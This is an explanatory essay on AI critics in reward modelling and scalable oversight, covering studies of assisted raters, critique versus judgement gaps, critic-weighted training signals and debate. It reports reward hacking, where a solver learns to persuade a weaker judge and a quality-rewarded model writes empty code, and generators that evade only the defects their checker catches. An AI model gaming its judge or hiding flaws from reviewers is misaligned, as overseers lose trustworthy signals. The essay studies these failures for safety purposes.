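If raters all read comments from the same critic, they may all make the same mistake, which won't cancel out across ratings, and the reward model will learn it. Suppose a critic flags every function that doesn't catch an error, and raters usually agree because the comment sounds sensible. The generator would learn to catch every error, including ones the user needs to know about. GPT-4's `/safedir` answer, which announces success even when the file is missing, already had this problem. Training on the critic's advice could make such defects more common.

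*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with other kinds of AI help. In the study, 416 raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Some raters worked alone. Others chose from up to three answers suggested by Claude Sonnet, or worked through smaller questions that Gemini had often already answered.

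AI suggestions hardly changed raters' overall accuracy. The majority vote of three raters was correct 62.5% of the time without suggestions and 61.7% or 64.5% with them, depending on the model. Accuracy rose where the model was right, but where it was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. Assisted ratings are about as accurate on average, but their errors are closer to the model's own, so a generator trained on them would get less correction where it most needs it.

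Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the change. Critiques may also affect raters differently, because they argue against an answer instead of proposing one. Still, a team that checks only whether critiques raise its raters' average accuracy could miss this kind of bias.

### Writing an answer, judging it and naming the flaw

A critic can inform a rater only about the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: producing an answer, telling whether an answer is flawed, and stating the flaw. To put all three on one scale, they had the model write two answers to a question and picked one in different ways:

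- **Producing:** pick one of the two at random.
- **Telling:** pick the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Stating:** have the model critique both answers and a person judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, then pick the answer with the less serious flaw.

They then measured how often the picked answer beat a random one. A perfect method would score 75%, because the random pick is the same answer half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

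On summaries, choosing by the model's yes-or-no judgement and choosing by its critiques both did better than picking at random, but the judgement worked better. It seemed to reflect problems that the critiques didn't mention, and this gap stayed about the same size in larger models. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary helped, but still seemed to fall short of the model's own judgement.

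The gap between telling whether an answer is flawed and stating the flaw depended on the task. As with summaries, the model was better at telling on a logic puzzle, but it was better at stating on addition and reading comprehension. The method favours stating in one respect, because the model can offer a critique it has little confidence in and the person will discard it if it is wrong. The researchers suggest that telling may have had the advantage on summaries because the model could have recognised a writing style that often goes with flaws, without detecting any particular flaw it could describe.

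To see why the gap matters, suppose a critic gives a 90% chance that the `/safedir` function is flawed, but its critique mentions only a poorly chosen variable name. The rater finds nothing else wrong and approves the function. Training then rewards the generator for the prefix check, even though the critic had rated the function as probably flawed.

Training could use the 90% directly, but then nobody could check the reason for it. A model that learns such judgements from human labels also learns the labellers' mistakes. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People would label the vulnerable code as safe, and the model would learn to accept it. A critique could still describe the vulnerability, and people might then be able to confirm it.

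The same method offers a preview of training that takes little compute, because picking the answer with the least serious known flaw rewards answers whose flaws the critic misses. Picking from four summaries worked better than picking from two, but picking from eight may have worked worse than picking from four, though the data were noisy. If the drop is real, a likely explanation is that a larger set is more likely to include an answer that looks clean only because the critic missed its flaws. Training a generator against the same critic would involve a much longer search of this kind.

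Larger models' answers were also harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise their own answers improved faster. The researchers didn't know whether this would continue if reinforcement learning were used to train models both to answer and to criticise.

*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, critics gave more helpful feedback but improved little at telling good answers from bad ones, and training sometimes collapsed. The paper therefore trains critics in two stages so that they learn both skills. A critic that can't tell good answers from bad ones may give useful advice on a flawed answer and equally confident advice on a correct one.

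### Better results without a human rater

In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), Gandhi, Xie and colleagues trained small critics to advise coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic read the record of what the agent had done and gave general advice, such as to stop repeating a failed command, but it wasn't supposed to suggest code. With a critic's help, six agents solved 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects.

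The researchers trained only the critics, so the agents would perform as before if the critics were removed. Some of the advice also had little to do with defects, such as reminders to submit the work as an agent approached its limit of 150 steps.

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, did train the generator. For each task, the generator writes eight programs, tests mark each one as pass or fail, and a critic scores how likely each is to pass. The generator then learns from a combined signal:

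signal = *A* + 0.5 × *ρ* × *S*

*A* measures how a program's test result compares with the group's average, and *S* does the same for the critic's score. The correlation *ρ*, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well the critic's ranking of the eight programs agrees with the tests, so closer agreement gives the critic more influence. The critic learns from the same eight programs, so it can adapt as the generator's mistakes change.

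The complete system raised the average success rate across six programming benchmarks to 48.3%, from 44.9% with training on test results alone. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues, the rate rose from 14.6% to 18.3%. After training, the system also uses the critic to choose which programs to run, so some of the gain may come from that choice rather than from what the generator learned.

The formula protects the generator from a bad critic, but it assumes that the tests are right. Suppose four versions of the `/safedir` function use the flawed prefix check and pass every test. The other four resolve the path safely but fail a test because an error message has the wrong wording. A good critic gives all four safe versions the same high score and the others the same low score:

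| Version | Test signal *A* | Critic's signal *S* | Combined signal with *ρ* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix check, passes the tests | +1 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Safe path check, fails a test | −1 | +1 | −1.5 |

Because the critic disagrees with the tests, *ρ* is −1 and the formula reverses the critic's advice. As a result, training reinforces the flaw more strongly because of the correct warning. This is an extreme case, but a good critic should disagree with the tests when defects are latent.

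### When a weaker model does the rating

The closest test of the full process replaces the human rater with a weaker model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a smaller Gemini model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the trained model learned to persuade the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

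In the other version, the same model also learned to criticise the solutions before the judge decided. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. With training on the known correct answers, it reached 77.3%.

This is encouraging evidence that critiques can improve what a generator learns from a weaker judge. But the critic also learned to nitpick, and in early trials critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no benefit. If the same holds for human raters, a company couldn't train one critic and keep using it while the generator changed. Mathematics is also a favourable test, because each problem has an answer that researchers can check.

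In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested only the ratings, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They report that in three of five combinations of models, a weaker judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers with a critic than when it saw only a defence from the model that wrote the answer. In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just repeated the critic's objections, so adding the critic didn't help.

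Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one. Accepting a wrong answer teaches the generator that the mistake is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This is a reason to tolerate some false alarms in training, provided they don't consistently favour worse code.

A critic can be weaker than the model it helps train. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) selects good critiques from a weak model and trains a stronger one to respond as it does when guided by them. The stronger model improved at following instructions and answering difficult science questions, though again no person rated the answers.

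### Passing tests with the defect still there

On SWE-bench Verified, a patch counts as successful if it passes hidden tests for the reported problem and doesn't break older tests. A critic can therefore raise the score without making successful patches safer. Suppose an agent solves 100 of the 500 problems without a critic and 180 with one, and 10% of the passing patches contain a hidden defect in both cases. The critic makes the agent much more useful, but the number of passing patches with hidden defects rises from 10 to 18.

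The tests also accept some incorrect patches. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, cites a study in which 28.5% of a sample from this benchmark had tests that accepted an incorrect patch.

Correctness tests can miss changes in maintainability. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave coding agents automatic warnings about functions that were becoming too complex. The warnings significantly reduced the concentration of complexity in the code but didn't affect how often it passed separate correctness tests.

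*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses an agent to rank passing solutions and shifts credit from the worse to the better ones. This could reward code that is easier to maintain, but only if the agent recognises such code.

*Beyond Passing Tests* describes an experiment in which a model was rewarded only for a quality score, not for passing tests. The model learned to write empty code or comments, which scored well because they contained nothing to criticise. The review found no well-documented study that used a learned model of readability or maintainability to train a generator and then measured the result independently.

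### One checker for training and another for people

Trębacz and colleagues want different checkers for training and for developers, partly because more false alarms are acceptable in training. A training checker can also receive extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted, whereas a deployed reviewer has to work with incomplete instructions.

The larger danger is that a generator learns to satisfy its checker. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it could become overly cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users. It might also avoid only the defects that the checker can find. Suppose a generator would make 100 defects and the checker catches 80 of them. If training eliminates those 80, the same checker would miss all 20 that remain when used as the reviewer in deployment. A reviewer that caught 80% of defects independently of the checker would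 find 16 of them.

In this example, the generator has improved a great deal, but the reviewer that helped train it no longer adds any protection. A review that found no defects would still look like evidence that the code was correct. A second reviewer helps only if it catches defects that the first one misses. Changing the prompt or lowering the tolerance for false alarms may not make it do so, especially when the reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, as they are at OpenAI.
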